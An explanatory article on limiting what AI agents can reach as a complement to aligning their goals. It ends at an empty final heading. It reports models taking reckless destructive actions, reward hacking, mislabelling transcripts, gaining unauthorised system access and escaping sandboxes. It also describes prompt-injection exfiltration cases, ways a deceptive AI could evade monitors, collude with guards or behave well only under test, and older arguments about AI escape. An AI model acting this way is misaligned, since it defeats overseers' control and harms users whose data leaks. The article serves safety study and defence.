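# Limiting what AI agents can reach as an alternative to aligning their goals

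## Two ways to lower the risk from an agent whose goals are uncertain

An AI agent is a model, usually a language model, that acts through software tools over many steps. An agent asked to fix a bug may search the code, edit several files, run the program, read the errors, try again and then email a colleague that the work is done, often without anyone checking the steps in between. Companies give agents access to mailboxes, databases, payment systems and servers because agents are of little use without access. That access has grown quickly. According to Anthropic's engineering article *How we contain Claude across products* (2026), the company would have refused a year earlier to give its Claude models enough access to take down one of its internal services, but such access is now routine there.

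Developers who can't be sure what an agent will try to do can lower the risk in two ways. The first is goal alignment, the training and testing meant to make a model want, and do, what people intend. The second is access limits, which include any measure that restricts what the agent can reach or do, whatever its goals. Anthropic similarly divides an agent's risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage one could do. The usual term for the second part is "blast radius", meaning the most damage an agent could do with the access it has. Anthropic says better training and safeguards have steadily lowered the likelihood of failure, while the blast radius only grows as models become more capable and people give them more access.

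### What counts as misalignment

A model is misaligned if it is disposed to pursue ends, or use means, that its developers and users did not intend. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) ran frontier models as agents in high-stakes simulations and saw some of them mislabel transcripts to influence what happened downstream, which looks like pursuing an end of their own. Unintended means are more common. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, which reports the model's safety tests, Anthropic wrote that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goal, and that its internal activity indicates awareness that the actions are transgressive. Reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend, is another example.

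Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), defines misalignment more exactly, as a property of a particular computation in a particular context. A computation is misaligned if it influences the output, or plausibly could, and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave). Under this definition, a model can be misaligned even when its visible output looks fine, and honest mistakes don't count as misalignment.

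An agent that misreads a folder's name and deletes the wrong one is not misaligned, but the damage is the same as if it were. The same is true of an agent that falls for a prompt injection, which is text planted by an attacker that the agent mistakes for instructions. Goal alignment in the strict sense doesn't prevent the first failure and only partly helps with the second. Access limits apply whatever the cause. Anthropic gives the example of passwords and keys. If they never enter the environment where the agent runs, nobody can steal them from there, whether the cause is a careless user, an attacker or a model with a "creative" idea.

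### Why tests cannot certify a model's goals

Developers check alignment mostly by putting a model in invented situations and observing what it does. Some tests concern conduct, such as whether the model will help with fraud. Others measure dangerous skills, as in a capture-the-flag exercise, where the model must break into a practice system to find a hidden string. All of these tests sample the model's behaviour, and how well they predict its behaviour in real use depends on how closely they resemble that use.

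*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) states the difficulty mathematically. A hypothesis θ describes what the model is disposed to do in every situation. Each θ fixes a policy π(a | h, z), the probability of taking action a after history h, given a cue z. The cue may be anything that correlates with being in a test, such as the style of the prompt. Two hypotheses θ and θ′ are indistinguishable under a test if they give the same probability to every set of results the test could produce. If the cue is present throughout the test, a model that behaves well everywhere and one that behaves the same way only when the cue is present will produce each set of results with the same probability, so no way of scoring the results can tell the two models apart. To show that such a cue-dependent model can exist, Santos-Grueiro used ordinary fine-tuning on a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B.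 The tuned model complied perfectly when its prompt openly signalled an evaluation and diverged on prompts that meant the same thing without the signal.

The theorem is conditional, and it matters in practice only if real models pick up such cues and act on them. Tests can still expose a bad model, but they cannot establish that a model with a clean record is a good one.

There is little doubt left about the first point. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, also from June 2026, Anthropic reported that the model's internal representations appear largely able to distinguish evaluations from real usage. The second point is less settled. The same card reports only modest effects on behaviour so far, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said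 they were in a test. But *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) describes two sets of experiments, one by Apollo Research with OpenAI and one by Anthropic, in which researchers suppressed a model's awareness of the test and misbehaviour increased. These findings are compatible, because a model may register more about being tested than it writes. Anthropic says Mythos 5's awareness is "not always verbalized". The suppression experiments seem more informative because they intervene on the awareness itself, although tampering with a model's internals could disturb other things.

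More realistic tests would help, but only up to a point. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, notes that some test awareness may be unavoidable, because many of the risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that nobody yet gives to models, and a model given such a task has reason to suspect a test. thezvi also points out that a model's awareness of tests undermines the assessment far more if the model is dangerously misaligned, which is when the assessment matters most. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* records that at least one outside evaluator has declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

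### Five ways to limit access

Most access limits are based on least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the permissions its current task needs. The idea is older than AI, and five tactics apply it, or something close to it, to agents.

Permission scoping sets what an agent's credentials allow it to do. For example, an office assistant that drafts replies can have permission to read the inbox and save drafts, but not to send or delete messages. Anthropic says a company can deploy an agent with read-only database access far more broadly than one that writes to the live system.

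Sandboxing puts the agent in an isolated computing environment that restricts the files, networks and programs it can access. A programmer might let an agent work on a copy of one project in a sandbox that contains nothing else from the laptop, so that a disastrous command would ruin only the copy. A virtual machine, which simulates a computer with its own operating system, isolates the agent more strongly than a container, which shares the core of the host's operating system. Most sandboxes need some connection to the outside, and egress control restricts which outside addresses they may contact, often to a list of permitted ones.

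A rate limit caps how many actions, or how much computing or money, an agent may use in a given time. A customer-service agent that can refund at most $500 a day will not empty the account overnight, however badly it goes wrong. (A common design is the "token bucket", an allowance that refills at a steady rate.)

Narrow tool access limits the kinds of action an agent can take. An AI travel agent with a web browser and a stored credit card could buy tickets. If it instead has only two functions, one that searches flights and one that holds a seat for a day, it cannot buy anything. This approach overlaps with permission scoping, and engineers use the two together, but scoping restricts a general tool instead of providing one built without the dangerous function.

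Segmented deployment limits a model, or its riskier abilities, to selected users or settings. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model in two forms. Fable, the form for general use, has extra safeguards that prevent certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork* describes a similar safeguard in an earlier version. When a classifier, a separate AI system, flags a request as possible misuse in those fields, an older model answers instead and the user learns of the switch.

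The classifier in that last example belongs to a third approach, monitoring behaviour. A person may approve each step, or a second model may scan an agent's actions and block the suspicious ones. Anthropic distinguishes between supervising what an agent does and supervising what it is able to do. A monitor has to judge every action and will miss some bad ones, whereas a sandbox with no passwords in it requires no judgement when the agent acts. But an agent that is allowed to send email can send a dishonest one, which a monitor might stop and an access limit can prevent only by removing email altogether. Many products combine the approaches, which makes it easy to credit a sandbox with something a monitor did, or the reverse.

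### A simple model of expected harm

A rough formula shows how the two main approaches combine:

expected harm = runs × chance of a harmful attempt per run × average damage per attempt

Goal alignment lowers the chance of an attempt. Access limits lower the average damage, which depends in turn on the chance that the limits fail:

average damage = (chance of failure × damage without limits) + (chance of holding × damage within limits)

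Suppose a company's agent makes a million runs, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful attempt. If each attempt does $1m of damage, the 100 expected attempts do $100m of expected harm. Better alignment that cuts attempts tenfold would reduce this to $10m. Suppose the company instead limits what the agent can reach, and the limits fail 5% of the time but otherwise hold the damage to $10,000. The average damage per attempt is then 0.05 × $1,000,000 + 0.95 × $10,000 = $59,500, so the expected harm from 100 attempts is $5.95m.

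| Measures in place | Attempts | Average damage | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | $1,000,000 | $100m |
| Alignment alone | 10 | $1,000,000 | $10m |
| Limits alone, failing 5% of the time | 100 | $59,500 | $5.95m |
| Both, limits failing 5% of the time | 10 | $59,500 | $0.595m |
| Limits alone, failing half the time | 100 | $505,000 | $50.5m |
| Both, limits failing half the time | 10 | $505,000 | $5.05m |

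Because the terms multiply, each approach is worth having even when the other is good. Which one is better depends on how often the limits fail. Limits alone beat the tenfold gain in alignment only if they fail less than about 9% of the time, and a stronger model that defeats them in half of its attempts raises the cost to $50.5m. Of the $5.95m in the better case, $5m comes from the few attempts that get through, so the company gains more by making the limits harder to break than by tightening them further. Even limits that never failed would leave a cost of $1m, because an agent can always damage what its task requires it to touch.

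A model's capability affects more than one term in the formula. *Section 4a* summarises part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic released only to selected customers in April 2026. It reports that Anthropic called the model both its best-aligned to date and the one that likely posed the greatest alignment-related risk. Both can be true, because if harmful attempts become ten times rarer but each does twenty times the damage, expected harm doubles. A capable model may also make the limits fail more often, for instance by finding a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it. Limits also fail because of ordinary mistakes. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The company traced them to a misconfiguration that had left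 a test environment open to the internet.

### What the formula hides

Nobody knows the values of these numbers for any deployed agent. Anthropic's August 2026 report breaks down its risk similarly, into the probability that misalignment occurs, the expected harm if it does, and the fraction of that harm that goes unmitigated. Watching behaviour would affect the last term. thezvi objects that this is an accounting identity, which is true but useful only to someone who can measure its terms. The objection also applies to the formula above, which helps show how the approaches interact but is a poor way to decide whether a given agent is safe.

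It also works with averages, which can hide how much the losses could vary. Suppose the 5% is the chance of a single flaw that all the company's sandboxes share. The expected harm is still $5.95m, but the company now has a 95% chance of losing $1m and a 5% chance of losing the full $100m. The attempts may also be linked. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that misalignment could spread from one running AI to others during deployment, in which case a hundred attempts would be closer to one large event than to a hundred small ones.

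The formula assumes that an attempt is equally likely in any run, but a model may choose when to act. If an agent can tell when a limit is down and acts only then, the limits fail in 100% of the runs where it makes an attempt, even if they hold in 95% of runs overall. That puts the company back at $100m despite its sandboxes. If the agent also holds back whenever it suspects a test, the figure of 1 in 10,000 was too low from the start. Present models may not be this calculating, but the evidence for that comes largely from those same tests.

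Finally, expected cost is a poor measure of risk when a single loss would be catastrophic. A one-in-a-million chance of losing $5.95 trillion has an expected cost of $5.95m, the same as the company's bill with limits alone, but no one could treat the two as equivalent. The philosophical debate over confining an AI has mostly been about such losses, where one escape is enough, so what matters is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. With a hundred independent attempts and limits that fail 5% of the time, that chance is about 99%. Cutting the attempts to ten lowers it to about 40%. To get it below 1% with a hundred attempts, the limits would have to fail no more than about once in 10,000 attempts.

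## The older debate over keeping a dangerous AI confined

Philosophers and AI researchers were debating how to confine an AI decades before anyone had an AI agent to sandbox. They mostly had in mind a superintelligence, a system far better than people at practically every kind of thinking, and they mostly doubted that it could be confined. Those doubts are one reason the field put much more work into aligning the goals of AI systems than into limiting what they can reach.

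### Bostrom's two kinds of control

The standard terms come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Capability control limits what an AI can do, while motivation selection shapes what it wants to do. Motivation selection is roughly what developers now call goal alignment, but capability control includes more than access limits. Boxing shuts the system off from the world except through a few approved channels. Incentive methods arrange its surroundings so that it benefits from cooperating. Stunting makes the system slower or less informed, and tripwires shut it down when a test detects something dangerous. One of Bostrom's tripwires is a fake network port, which an AI would use only if it wanted to reach the internet.

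Bostrom sees merit in boxing because it is easy to set up, works on systems whose designers never thought about safety, and combines with most other methods. It is also unlikely to backfire, since a box may fail to prevent a catastrophe but will rarely cause one. Motivation selection is riskier in that respect. An AI with the final goal of making people happy might copy their minds into a computer and replay one minute of bliss forever. It might do this even if it understood that its programmers meant something else, because doing what they meant is not its goal.

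Bostrom calls capability control "at best, a temporary and auxiliary measure". Unless the keepers plan to confine a superintelligence forever, they will have to get its motives right at some point. They need to do this before the AI becomes superintelligent, because it would then have reason to resist any change to its goals, but not while it is still too simple to represent human values well enough to adopt them.

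Confinement also does nothing about other people's AIs. *Superintelligence 13*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book *Superintelligence*, says that boxing, stunting and tripwires seem only to stall a superintelligence, and that someone less careful may then build an unconfined one that overtakes it. This is true, but aligning one developer's AI would stop a careless rival only if that AI were powerful enough, and free enough, to intervene against the rival's, which many people would find alarming in itself.

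### Why a box might fail

The simplest objection to total confinement is that a system that affects nothing is useless. Bostrom adds that nobody could study it safely, because observing it lets information out. An AI that expected engineers to examine its memory use, or the traces it left after a shutdown, could use its behavior to influence them. For example, it might malfunction in the way most likely to make them switch it on again.

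A confined AI is useful only if it has some channel to the outside world. That doesn't settle whether confinement can work, because some channels allow far less influence than others. A pocket calculator is useful even though its only output is a short row of digits. It is harder to say how much good an AI can do through a channel narrow enough to be safe, because that depends on the job. A system that looks for proofs needs much less access than one that runs a company's servers.

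A second difficulty is that people read the AI's output and can be persuaded by it. An AI with no internet connection might talk a keeper into providing one. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, gave an early version of this argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He asks the reader to imagine being confined to a house, with limited contact with masters who think a million times more slowly. At that ratio, a minute of the masters' time gives the prisoner nearly two years to plan. Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner could eventually offer "helpful advice" that would happen to set it free. The advice wouldn't have to include a plea or a lie, because engineers may free an AI unintentionally by building a design they don't fully understand.

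A clever enough AI may also find flaws in its confinement that its keepers missed. Bostrom gives the example of a computer with no robot arms or network connection, which might still be able to generate radio waves by moving the electrons in its circuits in particular patterns. A metal mesh around the machine would block the waves, but there may be many similar flaws that nobody has thought of.

Withholding information has the same weakness. An AI given only facts about peptide chemistry might still use what the data include and leave out to infer a good deal about human science, the instruments chemists use and the kind of minds that built them.

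Past surprises are good evidence that there will be more, but they don't show that every form of confinement can be escaped. Intelligence helps an AI find a flaw only if there is one. A machine without network hardware gives the AI fewer places to look for flaws than a sandbox made of millions of lines of code, which favours simple barriers over elaborate ones.

### The AI-box role-plays

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, turned the persuasion argument into a game to support the claim that a transhuman intelligence "can take over a human mind through a text-only terminal". One person plays the AI and another plays the gatekeeper, and the two talk by text, usually for two hours. The AI player wins if the gatekeeper agrees to let the AI out. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* summarises the main rules. The AI player may not offer real bribes or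 make real threats, the gatekeeper must keep talking for the full time, and a release counts only if the gatekeeper grants it knowingly.

According to the wiki article *AI-box experiment*, Yudkowsky played the AI five times, winning both games in 2002 and one of three later ones. Many onlookers couldn't believe the wins. In *Shut up and do the impossible*, Yudkowsky quotes one who suspected either a fake or "some kind of evil genius with creepy mind-control powers".

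Other people have had mixed results. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reported winning once as gatekeeper and once as the AI. Tuxedage then played the AI twice more to find out whether the win as the AI was luck, and lost both times (*AI Box Experiment Update #3*).

These games are very weak evidence about AI. Only a handful took place, and the players were volunteers who had sought out the contest, none of them superhuman. Yudkowsky kept the conversations secret, so nobody can check what worked. The rules also distort the result in both directions. A real gatekeeper could walk away from the screen, but a real AI could offer more than words, such as a treatment for the gatekeeper's sick child.

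The games do refute the claim that no sensible person would ever open the box. This matters because an AI with many gatekeepers needs to persuade only one of them. But in the game, the person who talks to the AI can also release it. A real laboratory could separate those roles by requiring the agreement of several people who had never talked to the AI, which would rule out the situation in the game. The problem Vinge raised about helpful advice from a confined AI would remain. At least one of the gatekeepers who let Yudkowsky out has continued to support some form of confinement.

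### Oracles

Another response is to build an AI that only answers questions, known in this debate as an oracle. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom examined ways to control one in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012). They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be dangerous.

*Superintelligence* argues that an oracle whose goal was to be accurate across all its questions would have a reason to manipulate people into asking easy ones. So Bostrom suggests giving it one question, a stored copy of the internet and a fixed amount of computation, and having it shut down as soon as it answers. The operators then reset the machine and load the next question. They could also run several oracles with different code and data, prevent them from communicating, and look at an answer only if all of them agree. Agreement would be some evidence of honesty, because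 oracles trying to mislead people would have many false answers to choose from and probably wouldn't all pick the same one. It would be weaker evidence if the oracles had similar training, because they might then lean towards the same falsehood.

Some answers are useful even from an oracle that nobody trusts. A simple program can check a mathematical proof, for example, even though finding the proof may take genius. When checking every answer would take too much work, the operators can check a random sample. If 5% of an oracle's answers are wrong, the chance that 60 randomly chosen answers are all correct is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%, so the sample would probably reveal the problem. Bostrom points out that a deceptive oracle could tell the truth whenever it expected people to be able to check. Its clean record would then be no evidence that it answers truthfully when they can't.

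An oracle can also gain much of the influence that its box denies it if people follow its answers. When someone asks how to do something, it may give step-by-step instructions or the code for an AI that will do it. Bostrom calls an AI that carries out commands a genie, and says that it lacks the oracle's best feature, which is being easy to box. Having an AI produce a blueprint for people to inspect would be slower than letting it build the thing, but Bostrom thought the extra speed hardly worth the loss of security. Companies that sell agents have decided otherwise, at least for models short of superintelligence, and their products are much closer to genies than to oracles.

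The idea still has defenders. The computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote in *Human Compatible* (2019) that if superintelligence were known to be only a decade away, developers should build an oracle with no internet access and tightly constrained answers.

### The case for confinement

Several imperfect barriers can together make escape unlikely. If an escape must get past four independent barriers that each fail 10% of the time, all four fail together once in 10,000 attempts on average. That is about the rate needed to keep the total risk of escape over a hundred attempts below 1%. *Controlling AGI Risk* compares this approach to road safety, where driver training, licences, road design and vehicle standards each prevent some accidents.

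The arithmetic depends heavily on the four barriers being independent. If there is even a 1% chance that one flaw defeats them all, the failure rate rises a hundredfold, to about 1%. A clever AI would search for such a flaw rather than just come across it by accident. Bostrom recommends pairing the box with a different kind of safeguard, a motive to stay inside it. A software flaw that opened the box wouldn't necessarily change what the AI wanted.

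Barriers are also easier to test than values, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains in the seventh essay of the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* Developers can hire a "red team" to attack the box. If an escape would take five steps, the team can test each step separately, so that a successful attack doesn't let anything out. Unlike a test of a model's values, an attack on a copy of the box is still informative when the attackers know it is a test, as long as they try their hardest. This advantage shrinks as the AI becomes more capable. People can't imitate an attacker much cleverer than themselves, and an AI used as the attacker might hold back on purpose. No one can be sure, either, that the copy has all the features that a superhuman attacker would use.

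The strongest argument for confinement is that it may only need to work temporarily. Carlsmith describes a "sweet spot" in which AIs are too weak to overpower humanity, given the precautions around them, but strong enough to speed up work on AI safety. Confining such systems for a few years could be very valuable, even if the same methods would never hold a superintelligence. *Superintelligence 13* similarly suggests that a controlled AI might help people reach a more stable situation.

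People would have to know when to stop relying on the box, which could be difficult because a model's abilities don't all improve together. A model could be mediocre at planning and already superhuman at finding software flaws, the skill it would most need to escape (whether today's models are near that point is disputed). It might also hide what it can do. The science writer Brian Clegg, whom *Superintelligence 13* quotes, thought Bostrom had given too little attention to pulling the plug, if necessary by shutting down the power station. That would work against an AI that is still in one place and has already aroused suspicion. Bostrom worries about an AI that avoids suspicion by behaving well until it is no longer in one place.

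### Carlsmith on options and motives

Carlsmith replaces Bostrom's two terms with option control and motivation control. An AI goes rogue, on this account, if its best way of doing so looks better to it than its best way of behaving. A simple inequality captures most of the idea:

p × S + (1 − p) × F > C

Here p is the chance that the rogue plan succeeds, and S, F and C are the values the AI puts on succeeding, failing and cooperating. Motivation control changes how the AI values those outcomes. Option control changes the AI's situation without changing what it values, by lowering p or making cooperation worth more.

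Suppose S is 100, F is −10 and C is 20. The AI rebels only if its chance of success is above about 27%. A barrier that cuts the chance from 50% to 20% therefore deters the AI from trying, even though an attempt would still succeed one time in five. If the developers also offer the AI something that raises C to 40, it rebels only if its chance of success is above about 45%.

In the simple model of expected harm, alignment reduces attempts and access limits reduce damage. Carlsmith's account shows that a barrier can also reduce attempts if the agent weighs its chances of success. But an agent that values success at 10,000 will try even with a 0.3% chance, and one that pursues a task recklessly may never weigh its chances. Offers have limits too, because a sufficiently powerful AI could take whatever people promised it. Carlsmith is more hopeful about bargaining with weaker systems, and opposes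 threatening AIs on moral and practical grounds.

Option control includes monitoring as well as access limits. Carlsmith compares monitoring to the guards in a prison and fixed barriers to the bars. Monitoring can fail even if the monitor recognises every violation it sees. If an AI can escape in five actions and a monitor checks one action in a thousand, the escape has a 99.5% chance (0.999⁵) of going unseen. An escape that takes a thousand actions has only about a 37% chance of going unseen, but the AI may finish before anyone responds.

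For Carlsmith, the central problem is that an advanced AI may use strategies that people couldn't have thought of or wouldn't recognise as they happened. There can also be too many ordinary strategies to block in advance. Carlsmith imagines a thief whose job is to protect a painting from an equally skilled thief. The guard might realise that there are countless ways to steal it, and that most of them look innocent until it is too late.

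### Guards as capable as the prisoner

If people can't foresee or recognise a superhuman strategy, they will need help from something that can. The obvious candidate is another superhuman AI, but somebody would have to guard that one too. Worse, the two might cooperate. A developer who surrounds one dangerous system with ten equally capable ones may have created a group of eleven that could do things no single member could.

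Carlsmith discusses several ways to make such collusion harder. In one, the developer plants fake attacks and checks whether the guard reports them. A prisoner can survive similar tests by behaving well almost every time and attacking once in a million tasks, but this strategy doesn't work for a corrupt guard. If it lets half of all attacks through, twenty planted ones will almost certainly expose it. If it lets through only one in a hundred, it will probably report the real attack and ruin the plan. The method works only if the guard can't tell real attacks from planted ones, and a superhuman guard might be able to. Carlsmith calls relying on such untrusted guards "an extremely dicey game".

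A less capable system can sometimes confine a more capable one, so the regress is not inevitable. Human guards don't have to be cleverer than their prisoners, and a proof checker can reject a false proof however intelligent its author is. Where checking an answer is much easier than finding it, a simple, well-understood system can supervise a far more capable one. Some restrictions, such as removing a network card, don't require an advanced system at all. But much of the work that people want from agents is harder to check. A company can't verify a business strategy mechanically, and it can't remove the network card from an agent whose job is to run its website.

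Collusion also needs a shared aim and some way to coordinate. Copies of one model may have both, since they share any flaws from their training and can guess what the others will do. Narrower systems with different training would be less likely to have both. Carlsmith prefers to build up superhuman oversight from weaker or more specialised systems that people have better reason to trust, with each generation helping to secure the next. This is plausible, but errors accumulate. If each handover had a 95% chance of going well, ten in a row would succeed only about 60% of the time.

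Some early AI guards may be too weak to scheme, in which case their motives hardly matter. Once guards are capable of scheming, developers need evidence about their motives, so they again face the problem that confinement was supposed to avoid. Carlsmith therefore thinks developers will probably need a "mature science of motivation control" by the time they build a superintelligence. He hopes that weaker systems, still safely confined, will do much of the research needed to create it.

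## How Anthropic limits what Claude can reach in three products

The agents on sale today are far weaker than the superintelligence in that debate, and their makers already confine them. In May 2026, Anthropic's engineers described how the company does this in three products: claude.ai, a chat service that can also run code; Claude Code, an agent for programmers; and Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), who often complains that the makers of sandboxes rarely document them thoroughly, called the account "fantastic". But most of the figures in it, and in Anthropic's other publications, come from Anthropic's own data or from studies it paid for, and outsiders can't check them. Outside researchers have also reported flaws that Anthropic describes less fully or not at all.

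### A temporary container for claude.ai

In claude.ai, Claude runs code in a container on Anthropic's servers. A program called gVisor sits between the container and the server's operating system and handles the code's requests. Claude can read and write files inside the container, but each session gets a new file system, which disappears afterwards. The code can't reach files or passwords stored on the user's computer because it doesn't run there.

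The container may have some access to the internet. Anthropic lets the owners of business accounts choose among no access, a default that allows only the services from which programmers download standard software, and a longer list that the owners write themselves.

This design leaves little for Claude to damage, but it also prevents Claude from doing tasks like reorganising a folder on someone's laptop. The main danger is to Anthropic's own servers and the other customers who share them, so before launch the engineers mostly did conventional security work, such as configuring networks.

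### Claude Code and approval fatigue

Claude Code runs on the programmer's own computer. It would be of little use without access to files, the network and the shell, the text interface for running commands. When Anthropic launched it, Claude could read files freely but had to ask before changing a file, running a command or using the network. This seemed workable because most users were developers, who could tell what a command would do.

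Within weeks, Anthropic noticed approval fatigue. The more requests users saw, the less attention they gave each one. They approved about 93% of requests. That rate alone doesn't prove that users were careless, since most requests were probably harmless and a careful person would have approved nearly all of them too.

Better evidence came in August, in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). (In auto mode, a classifier approves or blocks actions instead of the user.) By then the approval rate was 97%. Anthropic had also hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands overall, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Real users may do better, because the testers were working on a practice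 project and had nothing of their own to lose, but fatigue is still the obvious explanation for the decline.

Anthropic's first remedy was a sandbox that lets Claude run most commands without asking permission. Commands inside it can read files, but they can write only in the project's folder and a few other approved places, and they can't contact an outside address without permission. The operating system enforces these rules on each command and on any program that the command starts. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that the sandbox cut permission requests among the company's own staff by 84%. That figure doesn't measure how much harm the sandbox prevents, but with fewer requests to answer, a programmer could give each one more thought.

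The limits on files and on the network depend on each other. An agent with unrestricted network access could send out any secret it read, and an agent that could edit any file could change the system to give itself network access.

The sandbox is off by default and applies only to shell commands, according to Anthropic's documentation. Claude's tools for editing files and fetching web pages follow separate permission rules, and some add-on programs run with all of the user's access. Even sandboxed commands can read nearly the whole computer, including files that hold passwords and keys, unless the user lists those files as off limits. For unattended work, Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* recommends running all of Claude Code inside a container, a virtual machine or a similar wrapper.

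### A virtual machine for Claude Cowork

Most of Cowork's users are not programmers, and Anthropic's engineers thought it unreasonable to ask them whether a line of shell code was safe, so they gave Cowork a fixed boundary instead. In the first version, the whole agent ran inside a virtual machine on the user's computer. The user chose a folder to share, and Claude could see only that folder and one that held its own settings. Users could let Claude only read the shared folder, read and write in it, or read and write but not delete. Passwords and keys stayed in the computer's password store. The virtual machine received only a temporary token with limited permissions, which Anthropic could cancel without affecting the user's login.

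A program outside Claude Code's sandbox decides, for each command, whether to enforce the sandbox. A persuasive planted instruction or a tired user's click can therefore let a command run outside the sandbox. In the first version of Cowork, nothing outside the virtual machine could grant exceptions.

| | claude.ai | Claude Code, sandbox on | Claude Cowork, first version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where code runs | Anthropic's servers | The user's computer | A virtual machine on the user's computer |
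| What it can read | Files in its container | Nearly the whole computer, by default | The shared folder and Claude's settings |
| Where it can write | Its container | The project folder and a few other places | The shared folder, if the user allows it |
| What it can contact | Software-download services, by default on business accounts | Only addresses that someone approves | A list of permitted addresses |
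| Where the user's credentials are | On the user's computer, out of reach | On the same computer, readable unless blocked | In the computer's password store, outside the virtual machine |

A misaligned Claude could still ruin every file in the shared folder. It could do more harm if the user added connectors, which link Claude to outside services such as email. Anthropic warns in its safety guidance for Cowork that isolation restricts where Claude's code runs, but not what Claude reads or does.

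Cowork has since moved closer to the design of claude.ai. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, Cowork now runs by default in temporary sandboxes on the company's servers, and the local version remains only for existing installations. The new sandbox holds only tokens that expire within hours, and the credentials for connectors never enter it. All its traffic passes through a filter that is outside the sandbox and that Claude can't reconfigure. Claude can still reach folders on the user's computer, but only those the user has connected, and only while the desktop app is open.

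### What training and classifiers miss

In February 2026, during a controlled exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine instructions. One of the steps was to read a file of credentials and send its contents to an outside address. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 tries with this prompt.

Claude did what its user appeared to want, so it was not misaligned in any ordinary sense. Anthropic's engineers think a human contractor with the same instructions would have done the same. The defences built into the model and its classifiers didn't help because they are designed to catch actions that depart from the user's wishes, and this instruction came from the user. The engineers concluded that only limits on files and the network would have worked. Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read credential files by default, so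 it would have provided only the network limit, and a tired user might have defeated that by approving the address.

Model-level defences do much better against other threats. In auto mode, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains, the classifier sees the user's messages and the actions Claude proposes, but not Claude's own explanations, which might talk it into a bad decision. These are some of the failure rates that Anthropic has published:

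| Defence | Test | Share that got through |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Prompt injection, one attempt | About 0.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Prompt injection, 100 attempts that adapt to its responses | 5–6% |
| Auto mode's classifier | 52 real cases in which Claude overstepped | 17% |
| Auto mode's classifier | 1,053 planted dangerous commands | 11% |
| Human testers | The same 1,053 commands | 86% |
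| Claude Code | One harmful prompt from a deceived user, 25 tries | 96% |

The tests differ too much to rank the defences, and the last row describes a single prompt, not such attacks in general. The 17% miss rate is based on about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. A stricter version missed only 6.6% of the same cases, but it blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, up from 0.4%, enough to bring back many of the interruptions that auto mode was meant to remove. The classifier has probably improved since. In a later test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three newer Claude models in auto mode.

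Someone who keeps trying will eventually beat a defence that fails 0.1% of the time, but a credential that isn't in the sandbox can't leak from it, however many times they try. If an access limit has a flaw, though, every attempt that uses the flaw may succeed. Anthropic's engineers say that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. They have seen Claude models escape a sandbox to complete a task.

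### Data leaving through a permitted address

Cowork's virtual machine could contact only a list of permitted addresses, which had to include Anthropic's service for programs that use Claude because Cowork can't work without it. Outside researchers showed that instructions planted in a shared file could make Claude upload the user's other files through that service to someone else's Anthropic account. The network filter let the files through because the service's address was on the list. Anthropic's engineers wrote that the sandbox had "worked perfectly" even though the data was exfiltrated.

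Anthropic now thinks of the list of services an agent may contact as a grant of abilities, where it once thought of it as a set of safe destinations. Permission to contact a service is permission to use everything that service can do, so a company that lets an agent download software from a code-hosting site may also be letting it publish the company's secrets there. Anthropic warns in its documentation that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can let data leave.

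Least privilege therefore has to cover which functions and accounts an agent can use at a service, as well as which address it can reach. Anthropic fixed Cowork by adding a filter that passes requests to the company's service only if they carry the session's own token, so the agent can't send files to a stranger's account. In the web version of Claude Code, a similar filter checks that the agent is sending code only to its assigned branch (a separate line of work in a project) before adding the real credentials.

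This takes much more work than listing addresses. Someone has to know what each service can do, and an online tool can change after a company has approved it. The problem also grows as an agent becomes more useful, because an agent that handles a company's sales, support and accounts needs many services, each with many functions.

Anthropic's engineers list the leak among the risks they missed, but The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch* suggests the company had some warning. The security firm PromptArmor documented the leak two days after Cowork's release. According to PromptArmor, the researcher Johann Rehberger had already reported the underlying weakness in claude.ai, and Anthropic had acknowledged but not fixed it.

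### Why home-built parts failed

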